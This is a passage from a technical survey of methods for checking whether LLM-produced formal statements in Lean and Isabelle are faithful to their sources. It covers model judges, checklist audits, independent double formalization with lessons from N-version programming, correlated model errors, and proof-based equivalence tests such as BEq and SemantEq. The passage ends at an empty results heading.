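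Many natural errors have no visible mismatch. Zhao and colleagues describe a miniF2F problem about an arithmetic series whose first five terms add up to 70. The Lean version contains `∑ k in range 5, a + k * d = 70`, but Lean applies the sum only to `a`, so the hypothesis means 5a + kd = 70, where k is some unrelated number. The direct judge accepted it. Another exercise refers to ideals of the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices, meaning two-sided ideals. The Lean version uses the same word, but Lean's `Ideal` means a left ideal when multiplication is not commutative, and with that meaning the theorem is false.

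Some natural errors are obvious. One *CriticLean* example asks for a proof that 572 is not a "juggling sequence". The Lean version defines the term by an unrelated rule about even and odd numbers and then claims that 572 does occur. The difficulty of a test therefore depends on how many obvious errors it contains, and the best test set for a judge consists of mistakes made by the formalizer whose output it will check.

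Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to accept an unfaithful statement. Huang and colleagues calculated that if Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged eight unfaithful candidates for a problem, and its errors were independent, it would reject all eight only 52% of the time on miniF2F and 16% of the time on ProofNet. They therefore gave the judge only the first candidate that compiled. These figures are based on invented errors, so the real rates are probably worse.

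### Checklists

A judge who gives a single verdict on a whole statement can easily miss a detail. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, divide the judgment into four questions and ask a model each one separately. The examples in the table are errors described earlier.

| Question | Checked for | An error it should find |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding: does it denote a concept from the source or the library? | every symbol | A definition of "only odd coefficients" that no polynomial satisfies |
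| Statement: does it mean what its source sentence means? | every formal statement | The swapped quantifiers in version C |
| Coverage: does it appear in the formalization? | every claim in the source | The missing equality case of an inequality |
| Inference: does it follow from the premises and steps? | the conclusion | A gap in the argument |

A formalization passes only if every item passes every question. If the judge can't decide on an item, the item fails. When an item fails, the model that wrote the formalization receives the item and the question it failed, and revises that part.

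Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-mini's answers with human annotations on a small set, apparently about 25 problems from each dataset. On whether a formal statement was faithful, the model agreed with the annotators 90.5% of the time on ProofNet, yet it accepted 73.3% of the unfaithful statements. Agreement was high because few statements were unfaithful. The published rates imply about 12%, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the annotators 88% of the time. On miniF2F, agreement was 94.0% and the model accepted only 9.8% of the unfaithful statements, so its reliability on school competition problems did not carry over to ProofNet's undergraduate mathematics.

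Together, the four questions also caught fewer errors than one might hope. On ProofNet, the coverage question caught none of the errors that annotators said it should have caught. Across the datasets, it missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the statement question had missed. Each question also adds its own false rejections. On e-SNLI, a collection of everyday inferences that the researchers formalized in Isabelle, the coverage question rejected 47.5% of the items that should have passed.

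The statement question was still useful. When Xu and colleagues removed it, more problems ended with a wrong output that passed all remaining checks. On ProofNet the share of such problems was 15.2% instead of 9.0%, and on e-SNLI it was 28.0% instead of 10.7%. A separate model judge decided which outputs were wrong, so its errors affect these figures. On ProofNet, it had accepted 72% of the outputs that annotators considered unfaithful.

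In one e-SNLI problem, a revision added the premise that x is human, which the source did not state. The judge missed the addition when asked the statement question because the premise was plausible and the judge supplied it from common sense, as a fluent back-translator does. Xu and colleagues suggest another check that traces every premise back to the source.

The audit in *FYAN* enforces such tracing. A language model first writes down the logical structure of the source, quoting the source verbatim for each part, before it receives any Lean. A second call reviews the result. A program then splits the source and the Lean statement into objects, hypotheses, claims and definitions, and the model pairs the parts and describes any difference. If the source assumes x > 0 and x < 1 and the Lean statement contains only x > 0, then x < 1 has no match and the program records an omission.

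The model doesn't decide whether the statement passes. The program gives each pair a grade:

- 3: the two parts are the same.
- 2: they are equivalent at a glance, for instance after a change of notation.
- 1: there is a real change, but it can be justified by a short argument, or the formal part implies what the source needs.
- 0: the parts do not match, or the comparison is unresolved.

The whole statement gets the lowest grade given to any of its parts, and only grades 2 and 3 pass. Ten good matches therefore can't outweigh a serious mismatch in one hypothesis. The audit costs about 0.15 yuan (about two US cents) per statement, twenty times as much as the direct judge.

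The boundary between grades 1 and 2 is the weak point, since it still depends on how the model describes a difference. The audit accepted the theorem about matrix ideals even though its record already showed that `Ideal` means a left ideal. No step required the model to compare that meaning with the source. The audit also rejected a faithful theorem about the intersection of two subgroups. Lean's library writes the intersection as `H ⊓ K`, and the model treated this as needing an argument.

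### Changing the labels

Zhao and colleagues compared their audit with a direct judge that used the same model, first against the original ConsistencyCheck labels and then against new ones. The original labels marked 150 of the 300 statements as faithful. Only 94 of the 150 kept that label under the new standard, which required a statement to restate the text, apart from differences that a reader can immediately see don't change the meaning.

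| | Direct judge | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Original labels** | | |
| Unfaithful statements accepted | 27 of 150 | 19 of 150 |
| Faithful statements rejected | 8 of 150 | 39 of 150 |
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 80.7% |
| **New labels** | | |
| Unfaithful statements accepted | 75 of 206 | 46 of 206 |
| Faithful statements rejected | 0 of 94 | 10 of 94 |
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 81.3% |

The direct judge is more accurate under the original labels, and the audit is more accurate under the new ones. Only 8 of the 56 changed labels were plain errors, such as the one for the theorem about permutations. Another 36 statements are equivalent to the source, but it takes an argument to show this. The other 12 rely on a reading or an assumption that the text does not state, such as the finite dimension of the inner-product space.

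Correcting the 8 plain errors alone could not have reversed the ranking. Under the original labels, the direct judge was right on 265 statements and the audit on 242, a lead of 23. Changing one label can reduce the lead by at most 2, so eight changes leave the direct judge ahead by at least 7. The reversal depends on how the other 48 statements are classified.

Zhao and colleagues argue for the strict rule on practical grounds. If two statements could count as agreeing because an argument shows them equivalent, somebody would have to decide how long the argument may be, and they see no natural limit. They also consider a false rejection less harmful than a false acceptance, since a rejection leads to one more round of formalization, while later theorems may build on a wrongly accepted statement. But many mathematicians would call some of the 36 statements faithful. In one problem, for example,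 the source describes ten numbers by a recurrence and the Lean version describes an infinite sequence by the same recurrence. The two are equivalent because any ten such numbers can be extended to an infinite sequence that satisfies the recurrence.

The new labels may also favour the audit. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed them without seeing the old labels or either judge's verdicts, but the people who confirmed them had built the audit, and the audit's grades follow the same rule as the labels. The direct judge's instructions also included this rule, but it still accepted 48 of the 56 relabelled statements.

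The audit accepted fewer unfaithful statements than the direct judge under both sets of labels. Under the original labels, however, the difference depends largely on how failed audits are counted. The audit failed to produce a valid record for 10 of the 300 statements, and Zhao and colleagues counted those as rejections. If they had counted them as acceptances, the audit would have accepted 26 unfaithful statements and the direct judge 27.

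## Formalizing the same text several times independently

The checks so far look for mistakes in a single formal statement. Another check is to have a second translator formalize the same source without seeing the first version, then compare the two. Suppose one translator forgets that the compact set in the extreme value theorem has to be nonempty, and the other includes this condition. The two statements then differ on the empty set, so somebody goes back to the source to check.

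Two independent translators rarely make the same slip, so if their versions agree, probably neither made one. Agreement is weaker evidence against mistakes that the source makes likely, such as leaving out a condition that its author never wrote down.

### How much an agreement is worth

Suppose that two translators each formalize a text faithfully 80% of the time and that their errors are unrelated. Both versions are then faithful for 64% of texts and both are wrong for 4%. If a quarter of these double errors coincide, the versions agree on a wrong statement for 1% of texts. The versions therefore agree on 65% of texts, and when they agree, the statement is faithful about 98% of the time (64/65).

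Now suppose that the translators tend to mistranslate the same texts. Each is still faithful 80% of the time, but both make the same mistake on 12% of texts. Each errs alone on another 8%, so both are faithful on 72%. They agree on 84% of texts, and only about 86% of those agreements (72/84) are on a faithful statement.

| Per 1,000 texts | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions faithful | 640 | 720 |
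| Both wrong in the same way | 10 | 120 |
| Versions agree | 650 | 840 |
| Versions disagree | 350 | 160 |
| Faithful share of the agreements | 98% | 86% |

In general, let q be the error rate of each version, d the share of texts on which both err, and s the share of those double errors that coincide. Then

faithful share of the agreements = (1 − 2q + d) / (1 − 2q + d + ds)

Translators that make the same errors agree more often, so a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that the translations are faithful. A single version was already faithful 80% of the time, and with shared errors the comparison raises that only to 86%, because it accepts 120 of the 200 unfaithful statements. Adding a third translator that makes the same errors would not remove any of those 120. The calculation also assumes that the comparison recognises any two equivalent versions, but proof assistants and solvers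 sometimes miss an equivalence.

### Keeping the versions independent

1. Choose translators with little in common, such as a person and a model, or models from different developers.
2. Give each of them the source and the text around it, but not the other's version or anyone's summary.
3. Fix in advance only what the comparison needs, such as the library version and the types of the variables.
4. Ask each translator to list the places where the source was unclear and the reading they chose.
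5. Compare the versions with a proof assistant or a solver.
6. If they differ, look for a concrete case that they treat differently, and decide from the source which version is right.

Asking one model twice may not produce a second version. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Surface Sensitivity in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, sent 50 pairs of identical requests to each of four OpenAI models, and the two outputs in every pair were byte-identical. Outputs vary more in other set-ups. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, failed on different *Verus-SpecGym* problems in different runs, so a rerun would have exposed many of its mistakes. A rerun helps less when a model misreads the text consistently, as GPT-5 did with the word "colleagues" in the Alloy study.

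Shared definitions can also hide errors. If two translators use a project's faulty definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients, their theorems can be provably equivalent but both wrong. The same happens if both declare n as a natural number and write n − 1 + 1 = n.

If the source text is ambiguous, the translators may choose different readings. The comparison then fails and reveals the ambiguity, although both versions may be defensible. If they choose the same reading, nobody notices that there was a choice.

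### Independently written programs

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method's reliability estimates assume that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

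Knight and Leveson mention earlier projects that had also duplicated the specification. One team wrote two specifications independently in a formal language and checked mathematically that they were consistent, which exposed faults before any programming began. In another project, the same person wrote the specifications in three languages, and Knight and Leveson call the independence of those versions "syntactic only".

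In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

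Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults affected programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. They do not blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment. They also hypothesize that compilers and tests catch the slips peculiar to one program and leave the common misconceptions. If so, errors in formal statements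 that survive Lean's type checker and a round of test instances would also be more likely to be shared than errors in general, so agreement at that stage would be weaker evidence of correctness.

Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work, which examined only whether failures were statistically independent.

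Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment by having 23 AI models each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those had no failures on the million inputs. Among the other 21, failures coincided on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

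One mistake caused most of the joint failures. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through them has radius 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. Changing the language did not help, since programs in each of the three languages failed together on 419 inputs. Changing the agent system helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed on at least one input, 65% of those from the same system and 55% of those from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

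Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, almost exactly the number on which programs in each language had failed together. Voting removed errors that only one program made, including those of a program with over 10,000 failures, but it did not remove the errors involving the circle.

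### How often language models share errors

Most measurements of shared errors in language models come from question answering. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate overall. The two best models available are therefore likely to make similar mistakes.

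The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found much less overlap. They studied errors that a model repeats in its default answer and in 15 further samples. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one of these errors. Asking Llama3.1-70B would therefore have exposed most of the errors that, by definition, asking Qwen2.5-14B again would have missed. Larger models made such repeated errors no less often, although their other errors became rarer.

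The figures of 87% and 9.6% aren't directly comparable. The legal study counts only models that failed, and those models had only a few wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues count every question on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, including those that Llama3.1-70B answered correctly. Their models also wrote answers freely instead of choosing from a list.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that fits the calculation above better: how often both models give the same wrong answer, out of all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong. For four pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. The two scenarios in the table correspond to 3% and 43%, so both are plausible, depending on the models. Errors should coincide less often in formalization,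 because there are many more ways to get a formal statement wrong than a multiple-choice question, unless the source suggests a particular error.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined whether a single model's agreement with itself predicts correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 50 answers per question from models of the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 answers in total. Questions with more agreement were more likely to have a correct majority answer, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1, the largest of the models, agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the corresponding error rate was 28%.

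The correlation was higher for every model on AIME, a math competition in which each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. AIME is probably the better guide to formalization, because both allow many different wrong answers, which seldom agree by chance.

### Two versions of clinical trial criteria

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested independent formalization on 96 texts that list who may take part in a clinical trial, using only the numerical conditions, such as a minimum age. One model, the Specifier, extracts the conditions from the text, and these become a Dafny predicate that is true for eligible patients. Another model, the Implementer, extracts its own conditions from the same text and writes a Dafny method that decides whether a patient is eligible. The Implementer sees the names and types of the Specifier's variables but not the thresholds. Dafny then tries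 to prove that the method and the predicate give the same answer for all values.

In a preliminary version, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text. Dafny verified 50 of 52 documents on the first attempt. This showed only that both models could write the list in Dafny, because any mistake in the list would have appeared in both versions.

Agreement was much lower when each model read the text itself. The table leaves out documents for which a model produced nothing that could be compared. A "gap" means the conditions were compatible where they overlapped, but one model found conditions the other missed.

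| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | Contradiction | Gap | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 91 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 83 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% | 91 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% | 96 |

Even GPT-4.1-mini produced matching formalizations for only 59.3% of the texts. The rate fell from 79% for texts with one to three conditions to 53% for four to seven and 15% for eight or more, as expected when a single mismatch makes the whole comparison fail. For one document, one version required an age of at least 18 and the other an age below 18, probably because an exclusion rule was formalized as a requirement in one of them. In another, the two versions differed only on whether someone aged exactly 18 may take part.

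Swapping the roles of the stronger GPT-4.1-mini and the weaker GPT-4.1-nano changed the result from 53.0% to 14.3%. This is probably partly because the method's parameters are the Specifier's variables, so the comparison leaves out any condition that only the Implementer found. An Implementer can easily match a weak Specifier that misses half the conditions, but a weak Implementer fails as soon as it misses one of the Specifier's. A comparison of two independent versions should therefore cover everything that either contains.

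Some contradictions may also come from the models following their prompts. The Specifier was always told to read the text literally, and the Implementer was always told to work out what the trial's designers intended. Maji notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the prompts. If newer models follow such instructions more closely, that might even explain why the newest pair contradicted each other most often, but the experiment did not test this.

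Maji had no reference for these texts, so the figures don't establish which version was right, or whether the versions that agreed were faithful. But if two versions differ, at most one is faithful under a given reading, so the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. With 40.7% disagreement, that minimum is about 20% for GPT-4.1-mini, and with 65.6% disagreement it is about 33% for the newest pair.

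Some of the agreements were worth little:

- One Implementer's method simply called the Specifier's predicate, so Dafny's proof was trivial. Without this case, the 14.3% becomes 13.2%.
- One agreed predicate was unsatisfiable, so no patient could ever be eligible. A single positive test would have shown this.
- In one document the models used different names for the same measure of sleep apnoea. The comparison could match only the body mass index, and the document still counted as an agreement.

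Three repetitions of the experiment gave nearly the same averages, but the results for single documents varied between runs. The newest pair got the same type of result in all three runs for only 51% of the documents, so a single comparison of two versions is weak evidence about any one text.

### Grouping many candidates

A model that formalizes a text ten times often succeeds at least once. In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that giving GPT-4 ten attempts instead of one raised the share of competition problems with at least one correct Isabelle statement by 19.5 to 26.5 percentage points. To help pick out a correct statement, they group equivalent candidates and prefer those from large groups, because correct versions are all equivalent while wrong ones tend to differ.

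In one example, the task is to multiply the recurring decimal 0.666... by 6, and the answer is 4. Of four GPT-4 outputs, two write the decimal as 2/3, one as 0.66 and one as 0.6666. The two correct outputs use different variable names but are equivalent, so they form a group of two. The incorrect outputs are not equivalent to each other, so each is alone in its group.

The comparison has to match up the variables of the two candidates, and the number of possible matchings grows quickly. When the conclusion is an equation or inequality, Li and colleagues avoid the matching by comparing only what the hypotheses imply about the final expression. As a side effect, the correct statement counts as equivalent to the useless theorem "4 = 4". To keep such candidates from being chosen, the method also has a model translate each candidate back into English, and bases part of the candidate's score on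 how similar the translation is to the source. With GPT-4, the combined method improved accuracy over simpler ways of choosing by up to 7.8% on one set of problems and 10.7% on the other.

The largest group is wrong when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it translates correctly. If GPT-4 had written 0.66 in five of ten attempts and 2/3 in three, the method would have preferred the wrong version. *Divide and Translate* (2024), which groups logical formulas in a similar way, reports that its model sometimes made the same mistake in the last step of every attempt, producing several formulas that were equivalent but wrong.

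Grouping can also save a reviewer time. After the method of Li and colleagues picks a candidate, it removes that candidate's whole group before picking the next. If ten attempts fall into three groups, the reviewer reads three statements instead of ten, and the differences between them show which parts of the source are hard to translate.

Later work has not settled how to choose among candidate formalizations. The 2026 survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* still calls checking the meaning of the formulas an open challenge. The approaches it lists include asking a model to pick the better of two candidates and training a separate model to recognise wrong translations.

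### Rewording the source

Rewording the source and formalizing it again also gives a second version. Feng and colleagues wrote 60 rules for rewording a theorem without changing its meaning, such as replacing "if ... then" with "whenever". They applied the rules to problems from miniF2F and an edition of ProofNet, and had four OpenAI models formalize both wordings.

The two outputs matched in only 19% to 56% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, but nearly all the mismatches arose because at least one output did not compile. Both outputs compiled in 602 pairs, and BEq+, the automatic equivalence check described earlier, found all 602 equivalent. Feng and colleagues welcome this result because it suggests that wording hardly affects the meaning of the output. But if a reworded source always leads to an equivalent statement, it can't provide a useful second opinion, because the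 new statement repeats any mistakes in the first. For the original wording, 12% to 24% of the outputs compiled but only 5% to 11% matched the benchmark's reference, so some of the 602 pairs probably agreed on an unfaithful statement. The number of such pairs is uncertain because BEq+ also misses some correct statements.

The result of 602 out of 602 may be overstated. Feng and colleagues give three examples in which rewording turned a correct output into an incorrect one. In two of them, both outputs appear to compile but not to be equivalent according to BEq+.

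One of these examples also shows how useful a disagreement can be. The source says that for n > 1 the integers modulo n are not a group under multiplication. When the text began with "Prove that", OpenAI's o3 model wrote

```
¬ Nonempty (Group (ZMod n))
```

and when it began with "We show that", o3 wrote

```
∃ a : ZMod n, ∀ b, a * b ≠ 1
```

which means that some element has no inverse. Feng and colleagues count the first output as correct, because it is equivalent to the reference, and the second as too weak. But `Group (ZMod n)` in Lean refers to any group structure on this set, whatever the operation, and ordinary addition provides one. The first output is therefore false, and so is the reference. The second is true, since 0 has no inverse, and it gives the reason why the source's claim holds. Agreement with the reference concealed the error, and the change of wording exposed it.

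Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, also found that wording affects whether the output compiles. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet paraphrased the ProofNet problems, the share for which its own first attempt compiled rose from 37% to 47%, while GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 10% to 7%. They measured compilation and textual similarity to the reference, not faithfulness. Their paraphrases also came from the benchmarks' formal statements instead of the source texts, so the new wording may contain details the formalizer added. Someone checking a formal statement should reword the source itself.

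### Versions from different kinds of translator

*HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in Chinese, combines independent translations by two models with several audits and expert review. According to its documentation, some puzzles may still contain misinterpretations shared by everyone involved.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a second translator that is not a language model. A parser with a fixed grammar analyses the English sentence, a program turns the analysis into a logical formula, and the solver Z3 compares that formula with the language model's version. The parser shares no training data with the model and does not rely on expectations about what the sentence ought to mean.

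It can also represent some ambiguities. "Every student has read a book" may mean that each student has read some book or that there is one book they have all read. Versions C and A of the extreme value theorem differ in the same way, by the order of their quantifiers. The parser's analysis can leave this choice open, so a model that chose either reading need not count as wrong. If the parser can't handle a construction, or Z3 reaches no result, the system gives no verdict. This keeps it from reporting false disagreements, but it also means that some sentences never get a second version.

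## Proving that two statements are equivalent in a proof assistant

A proof assistant can help compare a formal statement with a reference or with another translator's version. The usual method is to prove each statement from the other. If both proofs succeed, the statements are logically equivalent, but they may not mean the same thing, because any two theorems are logically equivalent.

### The problem of two true statements

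Version A of the extreme value theorem is faithful, and version C, with the quantifiers swapped, says almost nothing. Both are true, so each implies the other. Here is a Lean proof of A from C, in which `sorry` makes Lean treat C as given:

```
theorem evt_C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry

theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
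    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  have h := evt_C hK hne hf
  obtain ⟨x, hx, hmax⟩ := hK.exists_isMaxOn hne hf
  exact ⟨x, hx, isMaxOn_iff.mp hmax⟩
```

The `have` line introduces C as `h`, which the proof never uses. The next line takes the extreme value theorem from Lean's library. A program that only tests whether the proof compiles will accept it, and so will one that also looks for the name `evt_C`.

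Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*. Lean now has proofs of both 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, so the two are provably equivalent. Any two false statements are also equivalent, because anything follows from a false statement. A better prover makes the problem worse because it can prove more pairs of unrelated statements equivalent.

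When both statements are already provable, a proof of one from the other can ignore its assumption. This problem is much smaller for open conjectures, because nobody can prove either version outright and the proof has to use the assumption. If a mistake has made one version easy to prove, deriving the other version from it would settle the conjecture.

### Equality by unfolding definitions

A much stricter test is *definitional equality*. Lean unfolds all definitions, carries out computations, and accepts two statements if the results are identical apart from the names of bound variables. Under this test, 1 + 1 = 2 is the same statement as 2 = 2. Swapping x and y in x + y = z gives a different statement, because commutativity is a theorem and not part of the definition of addition. The test even treats n and 0 + n as different, because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number.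 This means n + 0 unfolds to n, but 0 + n does not unfold until n has a value.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, measured how many good translations this test rejects. They paired 200 model translations of ProofNet exercises with the benchmark's references, and four experts judged 70 of the pairs equivalent. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. BLEU measures how much two texts' word sequences overlap. The model judge compared back-translations of the two statements, and its verdict was the majority vote of 16 answers.

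| Check | Accepted of 70 equivalent pairs | Accepted of 130 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional equality | 8 | 0 |
| BLEU, at its best threshold | 17 | 10 |
| Model judge (DeepSeek-V2.5) | 60 | 25 |
| BEq | 51 | 0 |

### BEq: short proofs with a few tactics

BEq is Liu and colleagues' own test. It starts from the idea that people regard two statements as equivalent if a brief argument shows it, so it allows proofs but restricts them. For each direction it works as follows:

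1. Assume the first statement by closing it with `sorry`.
2. Run `exact?`, a command that searches the library and the available assumptions for something that proves the second statement.
3. If that fails, ask a language model for several short proofs that use only eleven basic tactics, such as `have`, `exact` and `rw` (rewrite).
4. Accept the direction if one of the proofs compiles and uses the first statement.

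Suppose that version D of the extreme value theorem assumes that K is closed and bounded instead of compact. This two-step proof derives D from A:

```
theorem evt_D {K : Set ℝ} (hc : IsClosed K) (hb : Bornology.IsBounded K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  have hK : IsCompact K := Metric.isCompact_of_isClosed_isBounded hc hb
  exact evt_A hK hne hf
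```

The first step turns D's hypotheses into A's, and the second applies A. The proof in the other direction is just as short.

In the test on 200 pairs, `exact?` alone accepted 47 of the 70 equivalent pairs, and the language model added 4. Liu and colleagues then had people judge about 580 further translations, and none of BEq's acceptances was wrong. BEq accepted 76 of 108 equivalent pairs from ProofNet and 158 of 162 from Con-NF, a benchmark based on a research project in set theory. The Con-NF figure is probably so high because a model wrote the benchmark's English texts from the formal statements, so a translation back into Lean tends to resemble the original.

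BEq's perfect precision depends partly on the weakness of its prover, a 20-billion-parameter language model that could rarely prove a ProofNet theorem from scratch. When Liu and colleagues allowed every tactic and sampled 16 varied proofs, BEq accepted 3 of the 130 non-equivalent pairs.

### BEq+: a fixed sequence of strategies

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, replaced the language model with a fixed list of Lean commands. The resulting test, BEq+, needs no graphics processor. For each direction it tries three strategies:

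1. Run `exact?`, but let it use only the assumed statement and no other theorem.
2. Match the conclusions. For A and D these are identical, so applying A leaves three things to prove: K is compact, K is nonempty and f is continuous on K. General tactics then try to derive these from D's hypotheses.
3. Derive the conclusion of the assumed statement as an intermediate fact, and try to finish the proof from there.

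Poiroux and colleagues published ProofNetVerif to evaluate such tests. It contains 3,752 model translations, each with its English source, a reference formalization and a human label for whether the translation is faithful to the source. Of the 1,142 faithful translations, the first strategy alone accepted 30.9%, and all three together accepted 48.3%. The researchers also found errors in 118 of the 371 references in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet and published corrections.

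The second and third strategies end with tactics that can draw on the library, so they can again prove two true statements equivalent even when their meanings differ. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pair that BEq+ accepted. The reference states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open neighbourhoods, which is a real theorem. The translation states only that two closed sets with empty intersection are disjoint, which is true by definition.

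To derive the reference from this translation, BEq+ sent Lean commands to prove "A and B are disjoint" by applying the translation. Lean instead used the same fact from the reference's hypotheses, and a library theorem about metric spaces then supplied the open neighbourhoods. The translation's name appears in the commands but not in the proof term that Lean's kernel checks.

### SemantEq: four kinds of allowed step

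Li and colleagues define which changes preserve a statement's meaning before they look for a proof. Two statements are *SemantEq* if a chain of allowed steps leads from each to the other.

| Step | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rearrangement | Reordering or regrouping the same parts | "K is compact and nonempty" becomes "K is nonempty and compact" |
| Bridge rewriting | Replacing an expression with one that a library theorem equates with it | "K is compact" becomes "K is closed and bounded" |
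| Change of variables | Adding a variable, or putting a particular term in place of one | A claim about every n becomes the claim for n = 2m |
| Structural weakening | Dropping part of a claim, adding a hypothesis and similar moves | "n is even if and only if n² is even" becomes "if n is even, n² is even" |

Rearrangement is not allowed to add or remove a basic claim, so it cannot append "and 2 + 2 = 4". The last two steps can lose information, but if they do, no chain of steps should lead back to the original statement.

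A *bridge* is any library theorem whose conclusion is an equation or an "if and only if", apart from laws of pure logic. In one competition problem about the average of 90 terms that contain sines, the reference statement multiplies the whole sum by 1/90, and the other version divides each term by 90. Two bridges connect them: (1/a)·b equals b/a, and a sum divided by a equals the sum of its terms each divided by a. Neither bridge involves sines, so the difficult part of the problem stays unchanged.

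Changing the type of a variable takes several steps. Suppose P is a property of integers. In one version of the statement, P holds for every natural number n, and in the other, it holds for every integer z that is at least 0.

| Statement | Step that produces it |
|---|---|
| For every natural number n, P(n) | Starting point |
| For every non-negative integer w and every natural number n, P(n) | Add the variable w |
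| For every non-negative integer w, P(w converted to a natural number and back) | Substitute for n |
| For every non-negative integer w, P(w) | Bridge: the conversion does not change w |
| For every integer z, if z ≥ 0 then P(z) | Bridge: a restricted variable is the same as a condition |

The chain back uses two other bridges.

Li and colleagues prove that SemantEq is an equivalence relation and that SemantEq statements always imply each other. They also prove that without bridges the steps cannot even add "x = x" to a statement. There is no such guarantee with bridges, because the definition assumes that library equivalences connect phrases with the same meaning, and some connect phrases whose equivalence is a substantial theorem. For example, Lean's library contains Wilson's theorem, which states that a whole number n greater than 1 is prime if and only if (n − 1)! + 1 is divisible by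 n. Using the theorem to rewrite its own left half, "n is prime", gives "(n − 1)! + 1 is divisible by n if and only if (n − 1)! + 1 is divisible by n". Taken literally, the definition relates Wilson's theorem to a tautology.

### Auditing the finished proof

The researchers' programs therefore add checks of their own. SemantEq-Eval searches for chains without a language model. It first tries to apply the assumed statement directly, then to simplify and rearrange both statements, and finally to rewrite them with bridges from the library. Four audits can reject what it does:

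- **Relevance.** Before searching, the program tries to prove each part of the goal without the assumed statement. If the reference is "√2 is irrational" and the translation is "√2 is irrational and 2 + 2 = 4", it can prove the second half alone, so it refuses the direction. This audit should also refuse the tautology obtained from Wilson's theorem.
- **Proof-term grading.** The program lists everything the proof term uses. It admits the assumed statement, rules of logic, bridges and a few harmless classes of fact, such as 0 ≤ 1.
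- **Explosion.** The proof may not derive a contradiction and conclude the goal from it. Otherwise "some number is both even and not even" would be equivalent to every other false statement.
- **Replay.** The program repeats the successful step without the assumed statement. If the step still proves the goal, the assumption was unnecessary and the program discards the proof.

The audits read the proof term and not the commands that produced it, so mentioning a name in the commands has no effect.

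### Results on ProofNetVerif

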